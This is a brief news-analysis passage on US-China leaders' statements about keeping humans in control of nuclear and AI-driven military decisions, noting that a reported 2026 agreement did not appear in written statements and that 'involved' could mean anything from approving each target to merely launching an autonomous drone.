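In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even if the United States and China both confirm it, "involved" could mean approving each target or only launching a drone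 that then chooses its own targets.
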